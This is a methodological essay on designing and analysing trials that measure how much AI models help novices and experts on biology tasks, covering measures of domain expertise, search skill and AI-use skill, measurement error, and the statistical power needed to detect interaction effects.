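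If a trial recruited only complete beginners and leading specialists, both groups would gain 7 points, and researchers might conclude that skill makes no difference to the benefit of AI, even though people with intermediate skill gain nearly three times as much.

People with medium experience may benefit least from AI. Aouad and colleagues describe a study of an AI-powered service system in which low-skilled people gained by relying on the AI and highly skilled people gained by adapting to it, but people with medium experience did not benefit. Perhaps they know enough to distrust a model but not enough to tell when it is right. There is little evidence on whether this happens in biology.

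### Being misled

The formula above can never give a negative uplift, because it assumes that a bad answer from the AI does no harm. In reality, someone may find the right answer by searching and then abandon it because a chatbot confidently disagrees. If *m* is the probability that she accepts a wrong answer from the AI, she loses *s* × (1 − *a*) × *m*. The full uplift is then:

(1 − *s*) × *a* × *r* − *s* × (1 − *a*) × *m*

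A high *r* also doesn't show that a person can recognise a correct answer. Someone who believes everything the AI produces accepts every correct answer, so her *r* is 1 even though she has no judgement. Her *m* is also 1. She always ends up with the AI's answer, so her success rate is *a* and her uplift is *a* − *s*.

The next table compares two such people with an expert who accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones.

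| | Success by search alone | Uplift if the AI is right 40% of the time | Uplift if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who believes everything | 20% | +20 points | +70 points |
| Skilled searcher who believes everything | 50% | −10 points | +40 points |
| Expert who checks | 60% | +11 points | +32 points |

On a test, the weaker AI harms the skilled searcher, who gives up good answers for worse ones, but not the novice, who would usually fail without it. The people most at risk may therefore be those who can search well but can't detect the AI's mistakes. Outside a test, the novice could also be worse off, since acting on a wrong answer may do more harm than having no answer.

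*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) likewise warns that AI may harm people who lack the skill to assess its output, particularly on complex problems. In one experiment it describes, among people of equal ability, those with the most accurate sense of when they were likely to be right gained the most. Trials that measure only domain expertise and search skill would miss this self-knowledge.

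People may also work less hard when they have AI. Aouad and colleagues show that a better AI can therefore reduce output. If an AI becomes more useful when it works but still fails just as often, people may put in less effort and have less of their own work to fall back on when it fails.

The formula also counts each attempt as a complete success or failure, so it cannot represent the biologist's use of a partial answer. It holds only if the AI is equally likely to be right whether or not searching would have worked. Suppose searching and the AI each succeed on half of a set of questions, and the user recognises every correct answer. If the two are independent, the uplift is 25 points. If they succeed on exactly the same questions, it is zero, and if they succeed on opposite halves, it is 50. Models learn largely from text on the web, so some overlap seems likely.

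### Whether better models make skill less important

The last table suggests that a more accurate AI could narrow the gap between experts and novices. When the AI is right 40% of the time, the expert succeeds 71% of the time and a novice who believes every answer succeeds 40% of the time. When the AI is right 90% of the time, their success rates are 92% and 90%, because good judgement adds little when there are few mistakes to catch. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. This is consistent with the table, since those novices would often have done better by copying the model's answers.

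Models also now do much of the work that used to require search skill. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes research agents, AI systems that plan an investigation, search, read, analyse what they find and write a report. Such an agent would do most of the steps in the tomato example, but the user still has to ask a reasonable question and decide whether to believe the report.

Even specialists have difficulty telling which parts of a report to believe. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a report can score well for overall quality and still contain citations that nobody can verify. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written reports on questions from their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among them. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of those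 claims contained a deliberate error, so the figure mostly reflects how often the specialists caught mistakes.

If specialists miss about four errors in ten, the expert's *m* of 0.1 in the last table was too low. Raising it to 0.4 eliminates her entire 11-point gain from the weaker AI. But the specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which AI agents challenged the existing verdicts and gave evidence, and the specialists decided each dispute. AI may therefore make up for some of the checking skill that people lack. Huang and colleagues did not test novices, who might have found it harder to decide which verdict was right.

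Ma and colleagues compared people with different levels of expertise using the same agent. They gave 20 professionals 30 minutes to build a system for predicting which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so the agent tended to invent a measure of leaving from some of the data and then "predict" it from the same data. This made the system look extremely accurate, even though its predictions could not be checked against who had actually left.

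The 12 novices produced more complete work than the eight experts, by about 15 percentage points. The experts' work was slightly more valid, at 59% against 50%, and they understood it better, averaging 51% against 22% on questions about what they had built. Two experts but no novices noticed the circular reasoning in their own work. However, three experts showed no understanding of their work after leaving most of it to the agent.

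The study had no group without AI, so it can't measure uplift for anyone, and its samples are too small for firm conclusions. But it suggests that who appears to gain more from an agent could depend on how the work is scored. Novices may appear to gain more if a trial rewards finished work, and experts may if it penalises hidden errors.

Skill at using AI also seems to matter. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data from 667 people and found that the ability to solve problems with AI was distinct from the ability to solve them alone. People who were better at understanding other people's perspectives did better with AI, but not without it. GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23. The difference may be this small because users could not make full use of GPT-4o.

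In its March 2026 report on Claude, Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months had a rate of successful responses about 10% higher than newer users, even after allowing for differences in their tasks and countries. They may have learned to use it better, or the people who adopted it early may have been more capable from the start.

Aouad and colleagues describe another economic model, in which better AI first narrows the gaps between people, because it makes up for differences in raw skill, and then widens them, because differences in judgement become more important. A trial using GPT-4 and one using a 2026 research agent could therefore find that different groups gain more, even if both trials were perfectly designed.

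## Measuring domain expertise and search skill

To tell which of these patterns is real, researchers need to measure how much biology each participant knows and how well they search. The trials described so far mostly sorted people by qualifications or laboratory experience, and OpenAI's 2024 study did not measure search skill.

### Four ways to measure domain expertise

A degree or job title is the easiest measure to collect, because participants can state it in seconds and researchers can verify it. It is also the crudest, since a professor who runs a laboratory may not have used a pipette for years, while a technician with no doctorate uses one every day.

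Questions about which laboratory techniques people have performed, and how often, relate more closely to the work in a hands-on trial. But the answers depend on memory and show exposure rather than competence. Someone who has cultured cells fifty times would give the same answer whether the cells grew successfully or were contaminated each time.

A knowledge test measures expertise by people's answers rather than by their own claims about what they know. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a study of people teaching themselves about LLMs, gave participants an exam before randomly assigning them to learn with an LLM or from other resources. It classed people with eight or more correct answers as advanced learners and everyone else as novices. A cut-off like this treats someone with seven correct answers the same as someone with none, but differently from someone with eight,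 so it is better to analyse the scores themselves.

Knowledge tests suit trials with written tasks but are less useful for laboratory trials, because a person can explain sterile technique perfectly and still contaminate a culture.

A practice task is a short, harmless version of the work in the trial. It most closely matches what researchers want to predict, but it takes the most time, needs graders and teaches participants something. If participants may use the web during the task, the score mixes domain expertise with search skill.

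### Active Site's biology experience score

Hong and colleagues surveyed participants in the Active Site trial about their experience of five kinds of laboratory work. Each kind had a subscore from 0 to 6, and the subscores added up to a total from 0 to 30. The averages were as follows.

| | Internet-only arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (0–6) | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Cell culture (0–6) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
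| Molecular cloning (0–6) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Delivering genes into cells (0–6) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Measuring genetic material (0–6) | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Total (0–30) | 4.4 | 5.0 |

The score is more informative than a degree because it covers the techniques that the trial required. Half the participants came from biological fields, yet 84% overall scored 10 or less. Classifying participants by subject would have greatly overestimated their laboratory experience.

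A weakness of the total is that more than half of the average score came from pipetting, a basic skill that students learn in many kinds of laboratory. A participant with 6 points for pipetting and none for anything else would rank above someone with one point in each of the five areas, even though the second person has tried everything. The cell culture subscore matches the cell culture task more closely, but it averaged only about half a point, so it hardly distinguishes one participant from another.

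The narrow spread of scores was deliberate, since the trial admitted only people with very little laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues found no sign that uplift depended on the total score, but their participants were all novices who differed only slightly in experience. The same scale would be more useful in a trial that also recruited experienced laboratory workers. Even then it would have a ceiling, because someone with five years of cell culture experience and someone with twenty might both score 6.

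### When a PhD is a novice's credential

An ecologist with a doctorate and many publications could score close to zero on Active Site's scale, because she may know a lot about statistics and fieldwork but never have grown a human cell. A virology trial that classified participants by degree would count her as an expert even though she has little relevant experience.

The entry rules that Gupta and colleagues used for their biology groups reflect this problem. Participants needed a college course in microbiology, cell biology or a related subject such as genetics, and courses in ecology, anatomy or nutrition did not count. But a completed degree in any related life science ruled people out. Someone with an ecology degree and none of the listed courses would therefore have failed both rules, the first for too little biology training and the second for too much.

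Researchers can avoid this by scoring expertise separately for each task. A plant virologist might then be an expert on one task and close to a novice on another. If a trial recruited people from several branches of biology, each task would be in some participants' fields but not others'. Researchers could then check whether AI helps the same people more or less on tasks outside their field. This would be fairer than comparing PhD biologists with students, because a participant's age, patience and familiarity with chatbots are the same on every task.

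### Self-rated search skill

*Just Google It* (2013), a survey of how humanities scholars do research online, treats domain knowledge and skill at finding information as separate influences on how people search. It measures that skill with seven questions about self-efficacy (a person's confidence that she can do something), each answered on a five-point scale. *Modeling Changes in Individuals' Cognitive Self-Esteem With and Without Access To Search* (2025) uses a longer confidence scale and a single question on which people rate themselves from beginner to expert.

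That longer scale has 14 items, such as confidence in writing a focused query or in telling relevant articles from irrelevant ones. In *Factor Analysis of a Search Self-Efficacy Scale*, Brennan, Kelly and Zhang (2016) combined answers from 327 people in eight studies, including students, paid online workers and members of the public. The average rating was 7.47 out of 10, with a standard deviation of only 1.36, and ratings did not differ significantly between studies. Brennan and colleagues concluded that the scale is probably not sensitive enough to separate people with different levels of expertise, though the narrow spread could also mean that nearly everyone searches about equally well.

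People rated themselves lower when the questions asked about more demanding skills. They gave some of their lowest ratings to using special search syntax and to finding articles as good as those a professional searcher would find. Specific questions may therefore produce more accurate answers than "How good are you at searching?"

Self-ratings predict test performance poorly. Mahmood (2016), in *Do People Overestimate Their Information Literacy Skills?*, reviewed 53 studies of information literacy, the ability to find, judge and use information. He found that people's self-ratings did not match their performance, and that in most cases the weakest performers overestimated themselves.

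If weak searchers overrate their skill and good ones don't, their ratings bunch together and hide the differences in skill that the analysis depends on. If everyone overrated themselves by the same two points, it wouldn't matter, because ratings used as a moderator only need to reflect people's order and the rough distances between them.

Education may also distort self-ratings of search skill. Palczyńska and Rynko (2020), in *ICT skills measurement in social surveys*, analysed interviews in which 3,896 Polish adults said whether they had ever done three basic computer tasks, such as using a formula in a spreadsheet, and later tried to do them. Among people who failed a task, those with more education and better numeracy were more likely to have said they had done it, while women and older people were less likely. Some who said so may have done the task once and forgotten how. If the same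 pattern holds for searching, PhD biologists who search badly will be especially likely to rate themselves as good searchers, and a comparison based on self-ratings will confuse domain expertise with search skill.

Asking people about a search they have just finished may not be a good way to measure their search skill. Urgo, Arguello and Capra (2026) developed a questionnaire that asks people how well they planned, monitored and adapted their work while learning through search. The answers did not correlate with how much people had learned, although some correlated with their other opinions about the task.

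A confidence scale can look scientifically respectable despite these problems. Mahmood (2017), in *Reliability and validity of self-efficacy scales assessing students’ information literacy skills*, found 22 such scales. The most common evidence that they measured the right thing was expert approval of the questions, and the most common check on their consistency was whether people gave similar answers to similar questions. But people who overrate themselves on every question also answer consistently. Researchers are still writing new scales. In August 2026, Zakharov, Traynor and Maybee presented one for students on online courses in *An Exploratory Factor Analysis of the Online Information Literacy Self-Efficacy (OILS) Instrument*. Factor analysis shows which questions people tend to answer alike, but not whether confident people search well.

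### Search habits and logs

Questions about past habits, such as how long or how often someone has used search engines, don't require people to judge their own skill. They made more sense when some people had never searched the web. Now that most people search routinely, frequency distinguishes them poorly, and someone with decades of practice can have repeated the same bad habits throughout. Brennan and colleagues note that such measures have not predicted search behaviour particularly well.

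Logs of queries and pages record what people do rather than what they remember doing, but they are hard to interpret, as are OpenAI's page counts. Someone who runs many queries may be checking carefully or failing repeatedly, and someone who stops after two may have succeeded quickly or given up.

Brennan and colleagues describe conflicting findings on whether expert searchers write longer queries than novices, and on how the two groups compare in number of queries, number of items opened and search speed. One explanation they cite is that expert searchers adapt to the situation. A good searcher may type two words when two are enough and fifteen when the topic is obscure, so no single pattern identifies an expert.

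Search logs are much more useful when researchers know the right answer and which pages contain it. They can then separate the queries a participant made before reaching one of those pages, which suggest difficulty, from the queries she made afterwards, which suggest checking.

### A pre-test of search skill

*Measuring Digital Skills* argues that only a test can measure a skill directly. For search skill, such a test consists of timed tasks with known answers. According to *Validated digital literacy measures for populations with low levels of internet experiences* (2023), researchers can score these tasks by the share that people complete or the average time they take, but watching people do them is slow, expensive and hard to scale. *The youth digital skills performance tests*, a report from the EU-funded ySKILLS project, also mentions time and labour as well-known disadvantages of such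 tests.

For a biology uplift trial, a usable pre-test could take about 70 minutes. That is less than 1% of the 156 hours of scheduled sessions in Active Site's trial, though it would be a substantial addition to the five-hour sessions in OpenAI's. It could have two parts:

- A ten-minute biology quiz without web access, covering the branches of biology that the trial's tasks draw on.
- Twelve web search questions with five minutes for each. Six concern biology and six concern unrelated subjects, such as local history, transport or consumer law.

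All the questions should be harmless, so that researchers can test people before any security checks and publish the test for others to use. A biology question could ask which insect pollinates a particular orchid, and a question outside biology could ask why a town closed its tram network. Each search question should have one answer that is unlikely to change, and finding it should require reading at least two web pages. For some questions, a prominent search result should give a plausible but wrong answer, because judging sources is part of search skill.

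Researchers should block chatbots and switch off AI summaries for everyone taking the test, as Active Site did for its internet-only arm. Otherwise a summary may answer the question, and the test will partly measure whether people read it. Everyone should use the same browser with no search history and take the test within a few days of each other, because search results change. A small pilot can check that people of average skill get about half the questions right. If nearly everyone gets 11 or 12, the scores will barely distinguish participants, which is also the problem with the confidence scale.

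Each answer gets separate scores for correctness, time and source quality. A wrong answer should be recorded as taking the full five minutes, so that people who guess immediately don't look like efficient searchers. For source quality, participants submit the page they relied on most, and a grader who knows nothing about the participants gives it two points if it is authoritative and supports the answer, one if it is adequate and none otherwise. Researchers should decide how to combine the three scores before they see any trial results, so that they cannot pick the combination that produces the most interesting finding.

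### Why half the search questions are not about biology

A good score on the biology search questions could come from searching well or from knowing what to search for. The outside questions help separate these explanations because knowing biology is no use in answering them. The invented scores below are for the plant biologist, the librarian and the novice from the tomato example.

| | Biology search questions (out of 6) | Outside search questions (out of 6) |
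|---|---|---|
| Plant biologist | 5 | 3 |
| Librarian | 5 | 5 |
| Novice | 1 | 2 |

The biologist and the librarian score the same on the biology questions. The librarian searches better, as the questions outside biology show, so the biologist must have relied more on what she already knew. The score on questions outside biology is therefore a better measure of search skill than the biology score.

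Subtracting the outside score from the biology score would give a very noisy measure of domain expertise. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from luck, mood and the choice of questions. If each set of six questions has a reliability of 0.7, and the two scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.5, the reliability of the difference is only (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The quiz without web access measures domain expertise more directly, and researchers can use the biology search questions to see how domain expertise and search skill work together.

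The outside questions should come from several subjects, since six questions about consumer law would mostly test legal knowledge. Participants should also mark any answer they already knew. The score will still partly reflect reading speed, general reasoning and effort. A short reasoning test would help account for some of this.

### Why the measurement has to come first

Participants should take the pre-test before random assignment, or at least before they learn which arm they are in, because people who expected an AI model and didn't get one may not try as hard on the test.

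Measuring search skill from behaviour during the trial creates a more serious problem, because access to AI changes how people search. In both Active Site's and OpenAI's trials, people with AI searched the web less. Participants in different arms who run the same number of searches can therefore differ in search skill.

In the invented trial below, each arm contains equal numbers of three kinds of people. AI raises everyone's score by two points and halves the number of searches they make.

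| | Searches, internet-only arm | Score, internet-only arm | Searches, AI arm | Score, AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief searchers | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Moderate searchers | 16 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Persistent searchers | 24 | 7 | 12 | 9 |

Suppose researchers classify anyone who makes at least ten searches during the trial as a heavy searcher. In the internet-only arm, the moderate and persistent searchers qualify, and their average score is 5.5. In the AI arm, only the persistent searchers qualify, and their average is 9, so the uplift for heavy searchers appears to be 3.5 points. The uplift for light searchers appears to be 2.5 points, because that group includes the moderate searchers in the AI arm. The analysis produces a false interaction effect of one point and overestimates the uplift in both groups. A larger trial would narrow the confidence intervals around these estimates without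 correcting the bias.

Some of Active Site's measures were more open to bias than others. Hong and colleagues collected their baseline surveys at the fifth of 39 sessions, after random assignment. Four sessions with an AI model cannot change how often people had grown cells before the trial, though they might change how people remember or rate that experience. The two arms' average experience scores were similar. At the end of the trial, 127 people took a reasoning test. AI probably didn't alter their reasoning much, but the 26 people with no result may have differed from those who took it.

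Opinions about AI are much more easily changed by the trial itself. Between the second and eighth weeks, people without the models became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people with the models became less convinced that it did. A survey of attitudes to AI in the last week would therefore have partly reflected which arm people were in.

Practice tasks have the same problem. Active Site's trial began with a pipetting exercise, but participants did it after random assignment. The AI arm typically passed it in about two days, compared with three in the internet-only arm, so the results already included some uplift and are not a true baseline measure of manual skill.

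### How much measurement error costs

Even a well-timed pre-test will misclassify some people. A weak searcher may happen to know two of the answers, and a strong one may score badly because of a headache. Both errors make the high and low scorers more alike in real skill, so any difference in uplift between strong and weak searchers looks smaller than it is.

The standard linear model assumes that uplift changes by the same amount for every extra point of real skill, and that errors in the test are random. Under this model:

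estimated interaction = reliability × true interaction

Suppose each extra point of real search skill reduces uplift by 0.5 points. If the pre-test has a reliability of 0.6, the trial's estimate of that reduction will average only 0.3 points.

A trial with an imperfect test also needs more participants. The test's random errors spread out the scores, which reduces the estimate's standard error (its typical error due to chance) to about 0.77, the square root of 0.6, times what a perfect test would give. But the estimate itself shrinks to 0.6 times what a perfect test would give, so it is harder to distinguish from zero. Making up for this takes 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, times as many participants. A trial that needed 300 participants with a perfect test would need 500.

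Lengthening the test may be cheaper than recruiting 200 people. Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.6 raises its reliability to 0.75, by a standard formula, if the new questions are as good as the old ones. The trial would then need 400 participants instead of 500.

Adding participants makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the shrinkage. To correct it, researchers have to estimate the measure's reliability, for example by giving some people a second version of the test, and adjust for it in the analysis. This works only if the errors are random. If highly educated people overrate their own searching, the errors depend on education, and there is no equally simple correction.

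Measuring one skill less reliably than the other can also make part of its effect appear to belong to the other. Suppose uplift depends entirely on search skill, which has a correlation of 0.5 with domain expertise. If a trial measures domain expertise perfectly but search skill with a reliability of 0.6, and the analysis includes both, the estimated effect of search skill will be only about 53% of its true effect. Domain expertise will falsely appear to have an effect about 24% as large as search skill's true effect. Researchers who use a careful biology exam but only one casual question about searching could therefore wrongly conclude that biological knowledge affects uplift.

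### AI-use skill as a third measure

Skill at using AI needs its own score, because biology novices can be expert chatbot users. The novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues had scientific or humanities backgrounds, according to Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI. Some in each group had experience in prompt engineering (writing good instructions for a model) or in evaluating LLMs.

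Asking people how often they use chatbots has the same weakness as asking how often they search. Questions about attitudes are no better, since someone can find a model easy to use because she never checks its answers. Hong and colleagues used a 12-item scale to measure how useful and easy to use people found LLMs, and both arms averaged close to 4 out of 5.

Researchers could test skill at using AI directly by giving all participants the same model and a few problems before random assignment, including some that the model is known to get wrong. The test would measure how often participants get correct answers when the model can provide them, and how often they catch its errors. Like the search questions, these problems should come from outside biology. Otherwise, biologists could catch errors because they know the subject and appear to be good at using AI.

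Many trials train participants to use AI before they start, which makes AI-use skill harder to study. Active Site gave all participants the same four hours of training before random assignment, to give them a common level of familiarity with LLMs. This helps prevent the trial from underestimating a model just because people don't know its basic features. But training is likely to help beginners more than experienced users, which narrows the range of skill and makes it difficult to tell whether uplift depends on skill.

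If training halved the standard deviation of AI-use skill, a trial with a perfect test of that skill would need four times as many people to detect the same relationship. With an imperfect test, the increase would be larger, because the variance due to real differences would fall to a quarter while the random errors stayed the same. A test with a reliability of 0.6, for example, would drop to about 0.27, and the trial would need nearly nine times as many people as without the training.

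Participants in Active Site's trial used AI differently despite the training. It covered image tools, but many participants never used them. Over the eight weeks, participants' use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that LLMs process. Token counts are as ambiguous as search counts, because a long conversation can result from careful questioning or repeated failure.

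Researchers who train participants to use AI should test their skill after the training and before random assignment, because participants will bring that skill to the tasks. They could also offer the training to a randomly chosen half of each arm. If AI then helped the trained half more, researchers could attribute the difference to the training. A difference between people who already use AI well and those who don't would be harder to explain, because the two groups may differ in many other ways.

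## Testing whether the benefit differs between groups

Once researchers have measured participants' skills, they need a way to test whether uplift depends on them. The usual method is a regression, an equation that predicts each person's score from a few characteristics. For a trial with two arms and two groups, it is:

score = b0 + b1 × AI + b2 × expert + b3 × (AI × expert) + error

Here *AI* is 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for everyone else, and *expert* is 1 for experts and 0 for novices. Their product is 1 only for experts in the AI arm. The error term covers everything else that makes scores differ, such as luck and motivation.

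Putting in the zeros and ones gives the average score in each cell. The table uses the earlier invented example, in which AI raised novices' scores from 3 to 5 and experts' from 6 to 7.

| | Internet-only arm | AI arm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | b0 = 3 | b0 + b1 = 5 | b1 = 2 |
| Experts | b0 + b2 = 6 | b0 + b1 + b2 + b3 = 7 | b1 + b3 = 1 |

The expert uplift minus the novice uplift is (b1 + b3) − b1 = b3, the interaction effect. Here it is −1, so novices gain more. b2 accounts for the experts' general advantage, which therefore doesn't affect b3. Zhang and colleagues tested experts only without AI, so their data can provide b0, b1 and b2 but not b3.

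With this coding, b1 is the uplift for novices, the group coded 0, though people often mistake it for the average uplift. A reader commenting on the statistician Andrew Gelman's *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) describes a study of hospitals that made this mistake. The coefficient for good safety leadership was about +1, and its interaction with hospital size was about −1. Leadership therefore seemed to help only small hospitals, but the study concluded that it mattered in general. Coding both variables as −0.5 and +0.5 avoids the problem by making b1 the average of the two groups' uplifts, and it leaves b3 unchanged.

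### Significant in one group but not in the other

If separate tests find that AI significantly helps experts but has no significant effect on novices, it doesn't follow that AI helps experts more. Gelman and Hal Stern explain why in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" Is Not Itself Statistically Significant*. Vanhove (2014) writes in *Assessing differences of significance* that experienced researchers as well as students routinely make this faulty inference.

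Gelman (2005) gives an example with two estimated effects, 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first is statistically significant. The difference between them is 15, but its standard error is √(10² + 10²), or about 14, because both estimates contribute uncertainty. A difference of about one standard error could easily be due to chance.

Even a large gap between two p-values can arise by chance. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), also by Gelman, compares a p-value of 0.2, which most researchers would dismiss, with one of 0.005, which many would call strong evidence. The estimates behind them are only about 1.5 standard errors apart, and two runs of an identical experiment would differ by at least that much 28% of the time.

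In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people with higher scores on a reasoning test were significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells in the internet-only arm (p = 0.020), but the relationship was not significant in the AI arm (p = 0.075). This does not show that AI makes reasoning ability less important, because the odds of success rose by almost the same factor for each standard deviation of reasoning score, 1.95 in the internet-only arm and 1.84 in the AI arm. When Hong and colleagues tested the difference directly, the p-value was 0.90.

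In his critique of OpenAI's study, Marcus does not test whether the benefit differs between experts and non-experts. He concludes that experts "really do seem to be helped", and that non-experts are less of a worry because few of them reached high scores. He points out that on each of the five tasks, more experts passed the 8-out-of-10 threshold with GPT-4 than without it, which would happen one time in 32 if each task were a coin flip. But the same people attempted all five tasks, so if slightly better biologists happened to end up in the AI arm, that arm would tend to do better on every task. Even if it were certain that experts gained, that would not show that they gained more than non-experts.

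### How precise each estimate is

Suppose a trial has *n* people in each of its four cells, and scores within each cell have a standard deviation of *s*. The precision of every estimate follows from two rules about variance, the square of the standard error. Adding or subtracting two independent estimates means adding their variances, and halving an estimate divides its variance by four.

- The average score in one cell has a variance of *s*²/*n*.
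- A subgroup uplift is the difference between two cell averages, so its variance is 2*s*²/*n*.
- The interaction effect is the difference between two subgroup uplifts, so its variance is 4*s*²/*n*.
- The pooled uplift is half the sum of the two subgroup uplifts, so its variance is a quarter of 4*s*²/*n*, which is *s*²/*n*.

The interaction effect therefore has twice the standard error of the pooled uplift, although both are estimated from the same people. The sample required to detect an effect with a given reliability is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the pooled uplift requires four times as many participants as detecting the uplift itself, and detecting an interaction half that size requires 16 times as many.

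The pooled uplift is two points in every row of the next table, but the number of participants needed to detect the interaction varies greatly.

| Novice uplift | Expert uplift | Size of interaction | Participants needed, compared with detecting the pooled uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 16 times as many |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 times as many |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | The same number |
| 5 | −1 | 6 | Fewer than half as many |

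*Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same pattern for trials that test two treatments at once. With a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the sample needed to detect an interaction quadruples each time the interaction halves, from 664 people to 2,656 and then 10,624. The abstract of *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* says that interactions are often modest, so it is safer to plan from the upper rows of the table.

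The factor of 16 depends on Gelman's assumption that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. He chose that size as a reasonable starting point for psychology and medicine, where a treatment usually helps different people by roughly similar amounts. Biology uplift could vary more between people, because a model that helps a novice greatly may not help an expert, or may even mislead her.

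Researchers usually plan a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is as large as they expect. In his original post on the rule of 16, Gelman (2018) calculated that such a trial has only 10% power to detect an interaction half as large as its main effect. The 10% of trials that do find a significant interaction overestimate it more than threefold on average, because only an exaggerated estimate can be significant. Published estimates of interactions from small trials may therefore be much too large even when the interactions are real.

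### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI reported accuracy gains of 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, but no standard deviation. The table below uses an assumed standard deviation (*s*) of 1.5 points, with 25 people in each cell.

| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert uplift | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.05 to 1.71 |
| Student uplift | 0.25 | 0.42 | −0.58 to 1.08 |
| Pooled uplift | 0.57 | 0.30 | −0.02 to 1.15 |
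| Interaction effect | 0.63 | 0.60 | −0.55 to 1.81 |

The experts' interval excludes zero and the students' does not, which is the situation Gelman and Stern warned about. The interval for the interaction effect includes everything from students gaining half a point more than experts to experts gaining nearly two points more than students.

The value of 1.5 is an assumption, but OpenAI's significance tests narrow the range of alternatives. The gain in total accuracy was significant before correction for multiple testing, which implies that *s* was below about 1.9, but not after it, which implies that *s* was above about 0.9. These limits assume that scores were about equally spread out in all four cells. Even if *s* were 0.9, the interval for the interaction effect would run from −0.08 to 1.34, which includes zero, so the difference between experts and students is not significant for any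 value in this range.

If the true difference were 0.63 and *s* were 1.5, a study of this size would have had only about an 18% chance of detecting it. The number of people per cell needed for 80% power is:

*n* = 4 × *s*² × 7.85 ÷ (interaction effect)²

The 7.85 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 80% power. With these figures, *n* is 178, so the trial would need 712 people in total, 356 of them with PhDs. The total would be about 260 if *s* were 0.9 and 1,140 if it were 1.9. Planning a trial around 0.63 would also be risky, since that estimate is so uncertain. If the true difference were half as large, the trial would need about 2,850 people.

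Researchers could recruit more novices to make up for a shortage of experts, but only to a point. With 120 experts in each arm instead of 178, they would need about 345 novices in each arm for the same precision. With fewer than about 90 experts in each arm, no number of novices would be enough, because the uncertainty about the experts' uplift alone would be too large.

### When the scale decides the answer

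Suppose AI raises novices' success rate on a task from 5% to 17% and experts' from 50% to 70%. Whether novices or experts gain more depends on how one measures the gain.

| | Novices | Experts | Who gains more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in percentage points | 12 | 20 | Experts |
| Success rate with AI ÷ rate without it | 3.4 | 1.4 | Novices |
| Odds ratio | 3.9 | 2.3 | Novices |

The regression above, applied to success rates, gives an interaction effect of 8 percentage points in the experts' favour. Logistic regression, which researchers often use for outcomes with only two values, works with odds instead. It measures the interaction as a ratio of odds ratios, here 2.3 ÷ 3.9, or 0.6, which favours novices. A trial would need about 800 people per cell for 80% power to detect the difference in percentage points, and about 1,100 for the difference in odds ratios. A large enough trial could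 therefore find significant interactions in opposite directions from the same data, and both calculations would be correct.

Hong and colleagues report their tests of moderators as ratios of odds ratios. For biology experience the ratio was 0.68, so the estimated odds ratio for AI fell by about a third with each extra standard deviation of experience. The 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 1.36, which is consistent with anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of about a third.

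The same trial shows how the choice of scale affects comparisons between tasks. With AI access, the success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher for cell culture and 6.3 points higher for producing a harmless virus. But the success rate with AI was 1.25 times the rate without it for cell culture and 1.54 times for virus production, which had a much lower success rate without AI. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is only an illustration.

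Some interactions have the same direction on any scale that keeps results in the same order. If AI helps novices and harms experts, novices gain more on any such scale. The same is true if novices score below experts without AI and above them when both have it, provided that AI doesn't harm the experts. The choice of scale affects which group gains more mostly when both groups gain but start from very different levels.

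Percentage points are usually the best choice for a question about risk because they show how many more people would succeed. If 1,000 novices and 20 experts attempted the task in the example, AI would add 120 successful novices and four successful experts. Experts would gain more per person, but novices would account for most of the additional successes because there are so many more of them. A risk estimate therefore needs the size of each group as well as its uplift.

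Percentage points are less reliable when the trial's task is easier or harder than the real one. Suppose a project requires two independent steps, each with the success rates above. The novices' chance of completing both rises from 0.25% to 2.9%, which is nearly 12 times as high but a gain of less than three points. The experts' chance rises from 25% to 49%, a gain of 24 points. The difference between the two groups' gains in points can therefore be much larger over a whole project than on one step. Odds ratios are useful for comparing tasks of different difficulty, but readers can't convert them into numbers of people without knowing the starting rates. Reporting the success rate in all four cells lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

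Another problem with scores out of ten is that the points may not be worth the same amount. On OpenAI's accuracy scale, strictly speaking, only a 10 meant that someone had completed the task. A rise from 3 to 4 and one from 9 to 10 count equally in an average, but only the second takes someone from failure to success. The experts' extra 0.63 points therefore can't be converted into a number of additional successes.

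### Floors and ceilings

A test can also create an interaction if it doesn't capture all of the gains. Suppose AI improves both groups by the equivalent of three points on a ten-point test. Novices rise from 3 to 6, but experts who start at 8 can reach only 10. The experts appear to gain one point less than the novices, and this interaction comes entirely from the test's ceiling.

A floor has the opposite effect. On a very difficult task, AI may help novices get much further without any of them passing. If it helps some experts pass, only experts appear to benefit.

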